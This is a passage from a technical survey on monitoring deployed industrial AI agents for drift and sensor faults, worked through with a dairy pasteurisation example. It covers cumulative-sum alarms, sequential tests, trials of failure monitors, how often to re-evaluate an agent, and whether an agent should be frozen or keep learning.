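One explanation is covariate shift, in which high vibration has become more common but half of the bearings with high vibration are still sound. The model then misclassifies 250 of the 500 bearings with high vibration and roughly 6 of the other 500, so its error rate is 25.6%. Another explanation is that more bearings have worn out, while sound and worn bearings each vibrate as they did before. In that case 500 are worn, and the model misclassifies 50 worn bearings and 50 sound ones, so its error rate is still 10%. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases. If the relation between vibration and wear could have changed in any way, the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

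Engineers can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled inputs only if their assumptions leave a single possible relation between those inputs and the correct answers, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs, so more unlabelled data would not help. No method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data therefore works for every kind of change.

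*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that assuming covariate shift is not enough to learn a good model for the new conditions if the learner has only old labelled cases and new unlabelled ones. The old and new inputs must also be similar, and some available model must work well on both. The paper describes pairs of tasks that look the same in the available data, but reweighting old cases greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other. This doesn't contradict the earlier eggnog calculation, which assumed that each product's error rate had stayed the same and used old cases of every product.

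Label-free estimates can still be useful when their assumptions roughly hold. Garg and colleagues' method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. The share of new cases below the same threshold is the estimated new error rate. If the model got 3.65% of old cases wrong, the threshold is set so that 3.65% of them fall below it, and if 9% of new cases do, the estimated error rate is 9%. On image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) instead uses disagreement between predictive models as a warning. Neither approach would help much with the dairy's drifting thermometer, because the readings would look normal and all the models would rely on them.

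Mathematical bounds on the error also depend on assumptions. The bound by Landers, which limits how much a frozen model's error can vary over a deployment, has three main ones:

- The inputs move continuously. A recalibration that shifts a reading by two degrees overnight would violate this.
- The expected error changes smoothly as the inputs move, and the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same over time.
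- As the inputs drift, the error changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the model's output.

The last assumption can fail even under pure covariate shift. A model's error can rise a lot if the inputs drift into a range where the correct answers are different but the model's output hardly changes. Landers simulated this 400 times with models trained to be insensitive to the drift, and the bound failed every time. It held only with an extra term for how the correct answers vary with the inputs, which engineers can't calculate from unlabelled data alone. The bound also limits only how much the error varies, so a model that is equally bad throughout would satisfy it.

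### A steady display and a cooling product

Suppose the dairy's outlet thermometer is accurate at first, then reads 0.1 °C higher each week. After t weeks, it reads T + 0.1t when the true temperature is T. The agent keeps the reading at 80 °C, so:

$$T=80-0.1t$$

After 12 weeks, the display still reads 80 °C, but the product leaves the heater at 78.8 °C. The average batch reached the lower limit of 79 °C in week 10, yet a chart of the readings would be flat throughout. If the valve had stayed in one position and nothing else had changed, the reading would have climbed by 1.2 degrees and the drift would have been much easier to notice.

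*Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults For a PEM Electrolyzer* (Ait Ziane, Zasadzinski and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in a simulated electrolyzer, which makes hydrogen by passing a current through water. In the simulation, a fault made the current sensor read 2 amperes too high. The controller brought the reading back to its target, which left the true current 2 amperes too low. Hydrogen production depends on the true current, so it would fall as well.

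They detected the fault by comparing the measured current with the controller's command. At a known supply voltage, a given command should produce a given current, so a mismatch reveals the sensor's error, which the controller can subtract. But the electrolyser's ageing could also change the current that a command produces, and the method might misclassify this as a sensor fault. The dairy would have the same problem if it tried to infer the temperature from the valve position, because deposits and valve wear change how far the valve has to open.

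Energy use gives more direct evidence. The heat that the product absorbs is proportional to its flow rate and its rise in temperature. If it enters at 5 °C, heating it to 78.8 °C instead of 80 °C takes 1.6% less heat. To detect this, engineers would need a steam meter that stayed consistent to well within 1.6% over three months. They would also have to correct for the inlet temperature, because product that entered 1.2 degrees warmer would cause the same reduction. Laboratory results might also reveal the problem, but they arrive days later, and a batch heated to 78.8 °C could still pass every test.

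Readings can also return to normal after a real disturbance. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) describes a chemical process in which groups of variables moved after a fault but settled back near their targets in about 10 hours. An engineer who first checked them the next day might have concluded nothing was wrong.

Feedback can even make cause and effect look reversed. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) gives the example of a distillation column in which returning more liquid to the top makes the product purer. The plant's records, however, show lower purity when more liquid is returned, because operators and the controller increase the flow when purity is low. Similarly, the dairy's records might show the lowest temperatures when the steam valve is most open. An engineer could conclude from them that opening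 the valve cools the product.

Independent measurements avoid these problems. In one test, Vyas and Mercangöz made the reactor's pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. The normal pressure is 3.0 bar, so a controller that relied on the sensor would push the true pressure towards 4.2 bar. The simulated safety system uses the true pressure and starts to act at 4.0 bar. If it had shared the faulty sensor, it would have read 2.8 bar at that point and not acted. A real safety system needs its own sensor, which could also drift, but probably not by the same amount at the same time.

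### The cumulative-sum alarm

The dairy already has a second thermometer for reference checks. Let d_t be the gap in week t, meaning the agent's thermometer reading minus the reference reading. A cumulative-sum alarm adds up these gaps after subtracting an allowance k, and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+d_t-k)$$

The total starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a limit. With k = 0.2 and no measurement noise, the drifting thermometer gives:

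| Week | Gap (°C) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

With a limit of 1.5, the alarm goes off in week 8, when the thermometer reads 0.8 °C too high and the product averages 79.2 °C. The average reaches 79 °C two weeks later, but some batches would already be below 79 °C in week 8 because temperatures vary from batch to batch.

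A lower limit would catch the drift sooner but cause more false alarms. Suppose each weekly comparison has an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. The last column of this table gives the approximate average time to a false alarm if neither thermometer drifts:

| Limit | Alarm without noise | Gap at the alarm | Time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
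| 0.8 | Week 6 | 0.6 °C | 9 months |
| 1.5 | Week 8 | 0.8 °C | 5 years |
| 2.4 | Week 9 | 0.9 °C | 49 years |

Five years sounds comfortable, but a plant with 20 such thermometers would get a false alarm about every three months.

Adding up the weekly gaps makes better use of the data than judging each week separately. If the dairy judged each week separately and wanted only one false alarm in five years, it would have to ignore any gap below about 1.07 °C. Without noise, the drift would not exceed that until week 11.

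The total also shows roughly when the problem started. It was last at zero in week 2, so engineers could look for repairs or knocks around that time. They would need a second total, with the sign of the gap reversed, to catch a thermometer that reads too low. Neither total would detect two thermometers drifting together, so engineers should occasionally check the reference, for example in an ice bath at 0 °C.

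### Continuous checks on outcomes

Outcome labels measure the error directly, but engineers who test them repeatedly also risk false alarms. If the dairy compared each week's error with the original error, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be:

$$1-0.95^{52}\approx 93\%$$

A sequential test allows continuous checking without this problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate an upper bound on the original error and a lower bound on the error since deployment. The lower bound is valid at every moment, not just on a date chosen in advance. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The chance of ever giving a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. The test also works when labels arrive late or several at a time. The guarantee assumes that cases are independent, but neighbouring batches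 in a plant often share the same milk, equipment and weather.

The choice of bound affects how soon the alarm can go off. The dairy's original test had 73 errors in 2,000 cases, or 3.65%. A simple bound that works for any loss between 0 and 1 puts the true error rate below 6.7% with 97.5% confidence, while one designed for error counts puts it below about 4.6%. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the alarm would need evidence of an error rate above 8.7% under the simple bound, but only 6.6% under the bound for error counts.

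When conditions keep changing, the test uses the average error since deployment, so a long record of low error can delay the alarm. Suppose the agent has an error of 4% for 40 weeks and then 20%. Even if engineers knew these rates exactly, the average would not pass 6.6% until eight weeks after the change. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any of these tests does. Engineers then judge the procedure by the average time to a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change, as they would a cumulative sum.

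Large increases in error are easier to catch than small ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay of its method gets shorter as the increase gets larger. Late labels add to that delay. If laboratory results take five days, an alarm based on them cannot reflect anything that happened in the past five days.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many automatic guesses. Suppose the dairy makes 200 batches in a week and pays for same-day laboratory tests on a random 20. A quick calculation from energy use flags 10% of the other 180 as errors. Among the 20 tested batches, it flags 5%, but the laboratory finds errors in 15%. The calculation therefore seems to miss 10 percentage points, so the corrected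 estimate is:

$$10\%+(15\%-5\%)=20\%$$

The estimate is right on average, even if the guesses are bad, as long as the tested batches are a random sample of the week's production. If the laboratory tested only suspicious batches, the correction would be wrong. An estimate using twenty tests is still rough, but good guesses make it more precise than one based on the tests alone. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with methods that use no labels, which rely on assumptions about how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Those assumptions are hard to check when conditions have changed.

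### Baselines by product and season

An alarm based on inputs or actions needs a baseline, a record of what is normal. A single average for the whole plant is misleading when the product mix changes. Suppose the dairy's steam valve is normally 60% open for ice cream mix, 55% for chocolate milk and 66% for eggnog. With the September and December product shares used earlier, the average opening rises from 59% to 61% without any fault. Valve wear could cause the same two-point rise. With a separate baseline for each product, the new mix would cause no alarm, while wear would raise the opening for all three.

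The production rate can matter too. Vyas and Mercangöz's baseline includes steady operation at 70% and 85% of normal production, as well as warmer and cooler water. Without these conditions in the baseline, their monitor could flag an ordinary slow day as a fault. They needed only about 25 hours of simulated operation because they could create these conditions at will, while a real dairy has to wait for them to occur.

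In particular, a plant with less than a year of data has no record of some seasons. It also cannot separate a seasonal pattern from steady wear. Write the valve opening in month t as a seasonal part s(t), which repeats every year, plus wear that adds c each month:

$$v(t)=s(t)+ct$$

Between January and July, the opening changes by s(7) − s(1) + 6c, and many combinations of season and wear would give the same figure. After a full year, engineers can compare a month with the same month a year earlier. The seasonal parts then cancel and leave 12c, a year of wear. One unusually cold January could still distort the comparison, so several years of data are better.

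One of Landers's datasets illustrates the risk. A model that predicts a city's electricity use was trained on data from January to April and checked on data from May and June. It then ran from July to December, and its error was high for a period in late summer, a season its development data didn't cover.

A new plant can rely more on reference checks in its first year because they need no seasonal baseline. Two accurate thermometers on the same pipe should agree in any season and with any product.

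Replacing old data in the baseline with new data can hide slow drift. If the gap between the two thermometers grows by 0.1 °C a week, it stays only 0.65 °C above its average for the previous 12 weeks, however large it becomes. So the dairy should also keep a fixed baseline from a period just after calibration.

### Finding the cause of a decline

According to the participants in the workshops reported by Rao and colleagues, it is often unclear what to do after a monitor finds something unusual. The dairy's engineers could start with three checks:

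1. Rerun the fixed test on the current agent and compare the result with its original score.
2. Score the agent on recent labelled batches, separately for each product.
3. Compare the thermometer with its reference, and measure how much steam the valve passes at several positions.

The thermometer comparison takes minutes and could reveal underheated products, so in practice it should come first. The results can combine in eight ways:

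| Fixed test | Recent error | Reference checks | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Pass | A false alarm, a harmless change, or too few recent labels |
| Same | Same | Fail | A fault that has not caused harm yet, or one the agent allows for |
| Same | Higher | Pass | A new product mix or material, or a fault in something without a reference |
| Same | Higher | Fail | The faulty sensor or machine |
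| Worse | Same | Pass | A changed agent that does worse only on cases that are now rare |
| Worse | Same | Fail | A changed agent that compensates for the fault |
| Worse | Higher | Pass | The change to the agent |
| Worse | Higher | Fail | Changes to both the agent and the plant |

The scores by product narrow down the possible causes in the third row. If the overall error has risen but each product's error has not changed, the product mix has changed. If only eggnog's error has risen, the engineers should look at its recipe, ingredients and settings. If every product's error has risen, the cause is probably something the products share, such as the steam supply or a sensor that nobody checked.

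In a small sample, an unchanged error rate can look worse than it is. If the agent's true error rate on eggnog is still 20%, there is about a 6% chance of finding at least 10 errors in 30 batches. With several products and frequent checks, one product will sometimes look bad by chance.

The right response also depends on the cause. Leest and colleagues note that a changed population may require retraining, while a fault in the data needs a repair. If the agent has learned to compensate for a fault (the sixth row), as the cooling controller BCOOLER did with some miscalibrated sensors, engineers should repair the equipment and update the agent together. For the last row, they should fix the sensor or machine first, then compare the old and new agents on the repaired plant or on a simulator that matches it.

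Language-model agents could help find the cause of a change. In one version of Vyas and Mercangöz's system, a language model receives the unusual measurements, active alarms and recent trends. It ranks the possible faults, lists evidence for and against each, and suggests checks an operator could make to tell them apart. Its answer is still a hypothesis that needs testing. For example, if the dairy recalibrates its thermometer and the error on the next labelled batches stays high, the thermometer was not the only problem.

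## Trials of monitors and repeated evaluations

An alarm rule that works in a calculation can do worse on real data, and it has to keep working after the next change. Researchers have tested monitors on census records, robot arms, welds and simulated 3D printing, and one study scored a deployed voice agent repeatedly for five months. None of these trials tested a monitor on an industrial agent in a working plant.

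### False alarms and useful alarms

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested five common drift detectors in simulated 30-day monitoring periods on census-income data. One detector, the population stability index, often gave false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 cases. The Merck plant would need about a year to produce that many. Correcting for the number of tests eliminated many false alarms but often made the detectors less sensitive to real drift.

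*What Changed?* (2026) tried to adjust several detectors until they gave no false alarms on artificial data without drift. Two of them gave false alarms at every setting. A third, a form of cumulative sum, reached zero only with a threshold so high that it missed every drift in one group of tests. The adjusted detectors that track prediction errors still went off when only the inputs had changed, a case in which retraining is the wrong response, according to the paper. The paper's own monitor made no mistakes, but it was tested only on artificial data.

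*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) objects that research judges detectors by detection delay and false alarms rather than by whether the response to an alarm helps. A detector could score well on these measures and still trigger retraining that makes the agent worse, so trials that include the response are more informative.

### A failure monitor that learns from each outcome

In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) studied robots whose controllers turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A failure monitor reads the controller's internal signals during each attempt and raises an alarm if the attempt looks likely to fail. Engineers usually train such a monitor once and freeze it. Their method, Streaming Failure Forecasting (SFF), keeps learning from one label per attempt, success or failure.

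The monitor is a small neural network. Its hidden layers turn the controller's signals into a list of features z, and its last layer multiplies these by weights θ to produce a risk score. SFF never changes the hidden layers. After each attempt e, it chooses the θ that minimises:

$$\sum_{k\le e}\frac{\rho^{\,e-k}}{n_k}\sum_{c\in k}\big(y_k-\theta^\top z_c\big)^2+a\,\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

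The full formula has one more small term for numerical stability. The label y is 1 if attempt k failed and 0 if it succeeded, and c runs over the n moments at which the monitor scored that attempt. Dividing by n stops long attempts from counting more than short ones. With ρ = 0.999, the influence of old attempts fades slowly. The last term, with strength a, pulls the weights towards their original values θ̄, so SFF at first ranks attempts as the frozen monitor does and departs from that ranking as outcomes accumulate.

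The alarm threshold changes only after successful attempts, because an alarm during a failed attempt is correct. If a success sets off the alarm, the threshold rises by 0.045, and if it doesn't, the threshold falls by 0.005. These changes balance when 10% of successes set off false alarms, which is the target rate. In one simulated test, Jadhav and colleagues let the threshold change after failures too. The correct alarms then raised it so much that the monitor caught only 29% of failures, compared with 94% under the original rule.

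For the main test on real robots, they replayed 434 recorded attempts by four controllers on SO-101 robot arms. Each monitor learned from ten attempts at one task, and later the recordings switched to another task without notice. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a failed attempt gets a higher peak risk score than a successful attempt at the same task. Guessing gives 0.5. After the switch, the results were:

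| Controller | Attempts | Frozen monitor | Reset when it detects drift | Reset at the true switch | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 75 | 0.492 | 0.524 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 120 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| π0 | 149 | 0.581 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 90 | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| Average of the four | 434 | 0.536 | 0.543 | 0.613 | 0.656 |

SFF's average lead over the frozen monitor is 0.12, with a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.16. Its lead over the monitor that resets on detected drift is less informative, because that monitor's drift test needs 30 attempts for comparison and only 15 warm-up attempts were available, so the test triggered for just one of the four controllers. It did trigger in the simulated tests, where resetting made the monitor worse than leaving it frozen. A factory usually knows from its schedule when a task changes, so the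 fairest comparison for a changeover is with the monitor that resets at the true switch, which SFF beat by 0.04.

The gain took time to appear. In the first ten attempts after a switch, SFF and the frozen monitor both scored 0.53, but in attempts 21 to 30 SFF scored 0.71 and the frozen monitor 0.51. Learning hurt performance before the switch, when nothing was changing, with SFF averaging 0.56 and the frozen monitor 0.62. Even after the switch, SFF averaged 0.656, so it still rated the successful attempt as riskier in about a third of the pairs.

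None of these real switches involved wear. Each task had its own version of the controller, so 38 of the 40 switches changed both the task and the controller, and the other 2 changed only the controller's version. The monitors also ran only on recordings. Jadhav and colleagues have not yet run SFF on a live robot, and five attempts were too few to set a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate, so its false-alarm rate on real robots is unknown.

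### Simulated wear and unreliable outcomes

Jadhav and colleagues did simulate wear, either by making the gripper's fingers more slippery or by weakening every movement. The last column shows SFF's AUROC minus the frozen monitor's while the robot was worn:

| Group of tasks | Simulated wear | Failure rate, normal and worn | SFF's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | Finger friction cut to 10% | 26% and 37% | +0.030 |
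| LIBERO-Goal | Finger friction cut to 3% | 12% and 38% | +0.046 |
| Spatial, new starting conditions | Movements cut to 70% | 17% and 29% | −0.011 |
| Spatial, researchers' own controller | Movements cut to 70% | 22% and 58% | −0.012 |

These results are mixed, and the paper gives no margins of error. SFF also gained 0.038 on a fifth group of tasks under weakened movements, but Jadhav and colleagues had used those tasks to design it. In every case the wear appeared all at once and stayed constant for 60 attempts, which resembles installing a worn part more than gradual wear. Jadhav and colleagues cite a study by Levy and colleagues in which continued updating restored a fault detector for mobile robots after a form of mechanical wear that was new to it.

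The simulations also changed the lighting, the objects' colours and the camera position. Across all these changes, SFF beat the frozen monitor on four of five groups of tasks, by 0.02 to 0.05. It didn't help with the controller the researchers had trained themselves, scoring 0.656 against the frozen monitor's 0.663. SFF had a clear advantage on the same tasks with another controller, so the benefit may depend on the controller. False alarms rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together, but otherwise stayed near the 10% target.

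SFF depends on prompt and correct outcomes. On the real recordings, removing half of the outcomes lowered its AUROC by 0.060, about half of its lead over the frozen monitor. Reversing a fifth of them lowered it by 0.036, and delivering each one five attempts late lowered it by 0.021. In simulation, missing and late outcomes did little harm, but reversing a fifth of the outcomes more than erased SFF's gain on two of the four groups where it had helped. If the dairy makes 200 batches a week and its laboratory takes five days, each result arrives about 140 batches late, far more than the five-attempt delay tested here.

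Acting on an alarm can also hide the outcome, just as replacing a bearing hides whether it would have failed. SFF lost at most 0.02 when a simulated alarm stopped the robot half of the time, but it could still learn from the other half. A dairy could not knowingly let underheated milk continue to the filling machines to learn the outcome.

### Updates triggered by drift

In a simulated trial of metal 3D printing, *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* used an alarm to decide when to update a model. In this type of printing, a laser melts the metal as a nozzle deposits it. The model, a neural network, predicts the temperature and depth of the melted pool, and a controller uses these predictions to set the laser's power. Partway through a print, the simulated steel changed over 200 time steps until 7.3% of it was a different grade.

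The alarm went off 239 steps after the change began. The system then collected 300 steps of data, trained a copy of the model on them, and compared the copy with the original on another 50 steps. It switched to the copy only if the copy's errors were significantly smaller. The alarm then needed 700 more steps to establish what was normal for the new model. The system therefore had no working drift alarm for more than 1,000 steps of a print lasting about 6,000.

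Another alarm came at step 4,871, although the researchers had injected no new fault. The nozzle rises as the print grows, and the updated model had learned from only a narrow range of heights. A second update improved the model's predictions. The alarm would count as false in a test that scored only injected faults, even though it led to a useful correction.

In a second print, the controller also had to keep the melted pool from becoming too deep. The pool exceeded the depth limit in 15.5% of steps with triggered updates, 18% with an update at every step, and 46% without updates. The paper appears to compare one print per method, so the difference between 15.5% and 18% could be chance, but 46% is clearly worse. The controller was supposed to stay within the limit with 95% probability, so even the best method exceeded it about three times as often as intended.

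How the system updates the model can also affect the next alarm. The researchers ran 30 repeats on a simpler simulated system with two sudden changes. When updates trained only small added layers, the monitor never missed the second change and gave false alarms after it in 3 repeats. When updates trained the whole network, the monitor missed the second change in 9 repeats. When updates trained only the last layer, the monitor gave false alarms after the second change in 23 repeats. This last result doesn't contradict the SFF results, because SFF updates the last layer of the monitor itself, whereas these updates changed the model being monitored.

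Triggers can also save labels, which is valuable in welding because inspectors have to cut a weld open to judge it. Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, used recordings of current and voltage to predict whether an arc weld was satisfactory. Their model first learned from overlap joints, in which one metal sheet lies on another, and later received T-joints, in which the sheets meet at a right angle. It divides the electrical signal into a sequence of codes z and predicts each code from the earlier ones. The alarm measures how surprising the sequence of T codes is:

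$$S=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(z_t\mid z_1,\ldots,z_{t-1})$$

When S is high, the signal is unfamiliar, so the system requests labels and updates the model. Hahn and colleagues replayed 53 successive stages of production, each with new combinations of joint type and welding settings. The system updated the model at 17 of them, so it needed 67.9% fewer labels than updating at every stage. Its predictions were worse at stages 10 to 15, but after stage 20 they were about as good as with updating at every stage. A model that was never updated got steadily worse.

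The study didn't test a fixed schedule of updates at every third stage, which would have needed about the same number of labels. It therefore shows that the model could work with fewer updates, but not that the alarm timed them better than a fixed schedule would have. Like other alarms based on inputs, the alarm would also miss a batch of wire that made welds weaker without changing the current or voltage.

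### Repeated scores of an interviewing agent

Engineers can also score an agent's work at intervals, but the scoring itself may change. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, examined this problem with an agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. The agent reads no plant data and controls no equipment, so its rate of change doesn't indicate how quickly a factory agent would change. But the measurement problems would be much the same for an AI maintenance adviser whose recommendations engineers rate by hand.

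Reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026. They used a nine-part checklist that included reply delays, frozen video and the structure of the conversation. Reviewer A scored some interviews in every batch, and reviewer B joined in May. In batches they both scored, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

The raw average of a batch is the agent's level on A's scale plus B's share of the recordings times B's severity. By 10 August, B was scoring 43% of the recordings, which changed the average by:

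$$0.43\times(-0.79)\approx-0.34$$

From 9 May to 10 August, the agent's scores rose by 0.48 standard deviations after correction for the reviewers, but the raw average rose by only 0.13. Over the whole period, the raw scores showed almost no trend, while the corrected scores rose by 0.53. Scores from reviewer A alone also rose, so the improvement doesn't depend on the correction.

Adding 0.79 to all of B's scores would not have made them comparable with A's, because B was much stricter about delays in replying, scored the structure of the conversation almost the same, and flagged fewer critical failures. Because both reviewers scored part of the same batches, Zhang and Esposito could estimate the difference for each part of the checklist. The overlap can't reveal a change in standards that both reviewers shared. A plant that replaces the language model judging its agent, or a laboratory that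 adopts a new test method, could likewise run the old and new versions on some of the same cases.

A checklist can also miss a fault. In a version of the agent the firm was testing before release, reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the nine checklist scores barely changed.

An outside measure supported the main result. Support requests about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to requests about technical problems. The firm had no comparable unevaluated agent, so this doesn't show that the evaluations caused the improvement.

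### How long an evaluation stays useful

The interviewing agent's reliability also changed at times when the firm had logged no new release. Zhang and Esposito estimate that these unexplained changes had a standard deviation of 0.086 in a week, which gives a weekly variance q of about 0.0074. If P is the variance of the estimate just after an evaluation, the variance s weeks later is P + qs. It reaches the square of a change of size D after:

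$$s=\frac{D^2-P}{q}$$

The largest observed change around a release was 0.20 standard deviations, and P was about 0.003, so s is about five weeks. After that, the firm could no longer tell from its last evaluation whether a change of 0.20 standard deviations had happened.

The five-week estimate is very imprecise, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks. Most of the unexplained movement came from one jump in late May. When Zhang and Esposito accounted for that jump separately, they found no clear drift in the remaining scores. They couldn't tell whether the jump came from an unlogged change, an update by the language model's supplier, or a different group of candidates. Five weeks is therefore only a rough warning about relying on old scores, rather than a fixed cutoff.

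### How often to evaluate

Frequent evaluations cost money, while infrequent ones let the agent get worse unnoticed. Zhang and Esposito derive an interval that balances these costs. The symbols are:

- h is the number of weeks between evaluations, and h* is the best value.
- c is the cost of one evaluation.
- q is the variance that unexplained changes add to the agent's reliability each week.
- κ converts uncertainty into money. It is the expected weekly loss for each unit of variance in the estimate of the agent's reliability.

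After s weeks, the expected loss from acting on the old estimate is κ(P + qs) a week. Averaged over an interval of h weeks, s is h/2. Adding the cost of the evaluations gives a total weekly cost of:

$$C(h)=\frac{c}{h}+\kappa P+\frac{\kappa q h}{2}$$

The first term falls as h grows and the last one rises. If P doesn't depend on h, setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum:

$$-\frac{c}{h^2}+\frac{\kappa q}{2}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad h^*=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}}$$

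P depends somewhat on h, because each new estimate draws on earlier evaluations. The approximation works when one evaluation's sampling error is small compared with the drift between evaluations. For the interviewing agent, a batch of 300 recordings has a sampling variance of about 0.003, and two weeks of drift add about 0.015, so the approximation is reasonable. The formula also assumes that losses grow with the square of the estimate's error, that κ stays constant, and that engineers can make whatever repair the estimate calls for.

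Suppose an evaluation of the dairy's agent costs 4,000 euros in laboratory tests and engineers' time, and κq is 500 euros per week squared. Each week without an evaluation then adds 500 euros to the expected weekly loss. The best interval is √(8,000/500) = 4 weeks:

| Interval | Evaluations, per week | Average loss from drift, per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | €2,000 | €500 | €2,500 |
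| 4 weeks | €1,000 | €1,000 | €2,000 |
| 8 weeks | €500 | €2,000 | €2,500 |

The totals leave out κP, which is the same in each row. If q were four times as large, κq would be 2,000 and the best interval would be two weeks. The square root reduces the effect of errors in the estimates, and an interval half or twice the ideal length raises these costs by only 25%. Even the wide uncertainty about the interviewing agent's drift would be tolerable, because if the best estimate gave four weeks, the ends of its range would give about two and eight.

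Zhang and Esposito don't calculate a best interval for the interviewing agent because they don't know κ or the full cost of a batch. A dairy would also find κ hard to estimate, but it could start from the cost of a spoiled batch and the number of extra errors a given decline would cause.

The formula suits gradual drift better than sudden changes. A new supplier or a replaced valve could make last week's evaluation obsolete, so the dairy should evaluate again after any such event, even if no evaluation is scheduled. An evaluation is also useful only if somebody can act on it. The interviewing firm received new scores about every two weeks but released only three changes to its agent in five months. If the dairy can replace a worn valve only at its annual shutdown and can't work around the wear until then, measuring the wear every month will save it little.

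## Whether a deployed agent should be frozen or keep learning

When a monitor shows that a plant has changed, somebody has to decide whether the agent should change too. Some researchers want agents to keep learning while they work, while safety engineers usually prefer a fixed version they have tested. The argument is mostly about learned controllers, but it also applies to agents built on language models. In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents whose models stayed the same still behaved differently because of the notes they kept. A dairy that wanted a frozen agent would have to freeze its notes, prompts and tools as well as its model.

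### The case for continual learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, criticise the common practice of training a controller, fixing it, and retraining it only after its performance has fallen. They name four kinds of change that a deployed agent will face:

| Kind of change | Example on the dairy line |
|---|---|
| Effects of the agent's own actions | Hotter plates bake on more milk, which makes later batches harder to heat |
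| Changes in the environment | The valve wears, and the milk arrives colder in winter |
| New goals | Managers decide that saving steam matters more than speed |
| Situations missing from the training | The plant starts making an oat drink |

Behdin and colleagues accept that some agents can stop learning, such as a checkers program that already plays perfectly. But a real workplace is usually too complicated for an agent to find a perfect policy during training, so another policy would do better in at least some of the situations the agent meets. If the agent still receives a reliable score for its actions, it can use that score to improve. They call this combination of a complicated setting and a reliable score "measurable deployment" and conclude that the best agents in it never stop learning.

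Periodic retraining uses information about how well the agent's actions worked, but only after a delay. Performance declines to a limit that people have set, recovers after retraining, and then declines again. Between retrainings, the agent gets a score for each action but doesn't use it. People also choose when to retrain and what to change, so the agent can't respond to a pattern they haven't noticed. Behdin and colleagues would count retraining as continual learning if the agent started it itself.

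Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum that a controller must swing upright and hold there while rust builds up in the joint. One controller learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps. They saved a copy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further learning. On a pendulum without rust, the later copies did as well as the controller that kept learning. On the rusting one, the copies got worse because they had learned on a looser joint and didn't push hard enough. The same thing happened across 30 runs. The paper doesn't report results for copies saved more often, so it doesn't show how frequent updates would have to be to keep up. The score also came from the pendulum's true angle, so this controller never had to learn from a faulty sensor.

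Mistakes in the paper's business examples do much less harm than mistakes in a factory. Cursor Tab suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. With continual learning, it made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Its developers collect data and release a new fixed version about every two hours, which is closer to very frequent retraining than to a controller that changes after every action. The ride-hailing company Lyft first ran long experiments that alternated between its old system for assigning drivers and a new one that learns from completed matches. The new system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

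### The case for a fixed version

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. One such system is a valve that sends underheated milk back to the heater. Engineers justify relying on it with a safety case, an argument supported by tests and analysis. The evidence covers one version of the system under stated operating conditions. After an update, engineers must either show that the old evidence still applies or collect new evidence. In their summary of the opposing view, Behdin and colleagues say that engineers can test a fixed policy exhaustively, list the ways it fails and establish its performance limits before it is deployed.

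Collecting that evidence can take a long time. Suppose the dairy wants 95% confidence that its agent underheats fewer than one batch in 10,000. If every test batch succeeds, the number of batches it needs is:

$$(1-0.0001)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\approx 30{,}000$$

At 200 batches a week, that is almost three years of production. A simulator could run the batches much faster, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulator. An agent that learned from every batch could not complete this test, because each batch would test a slightly different agent.

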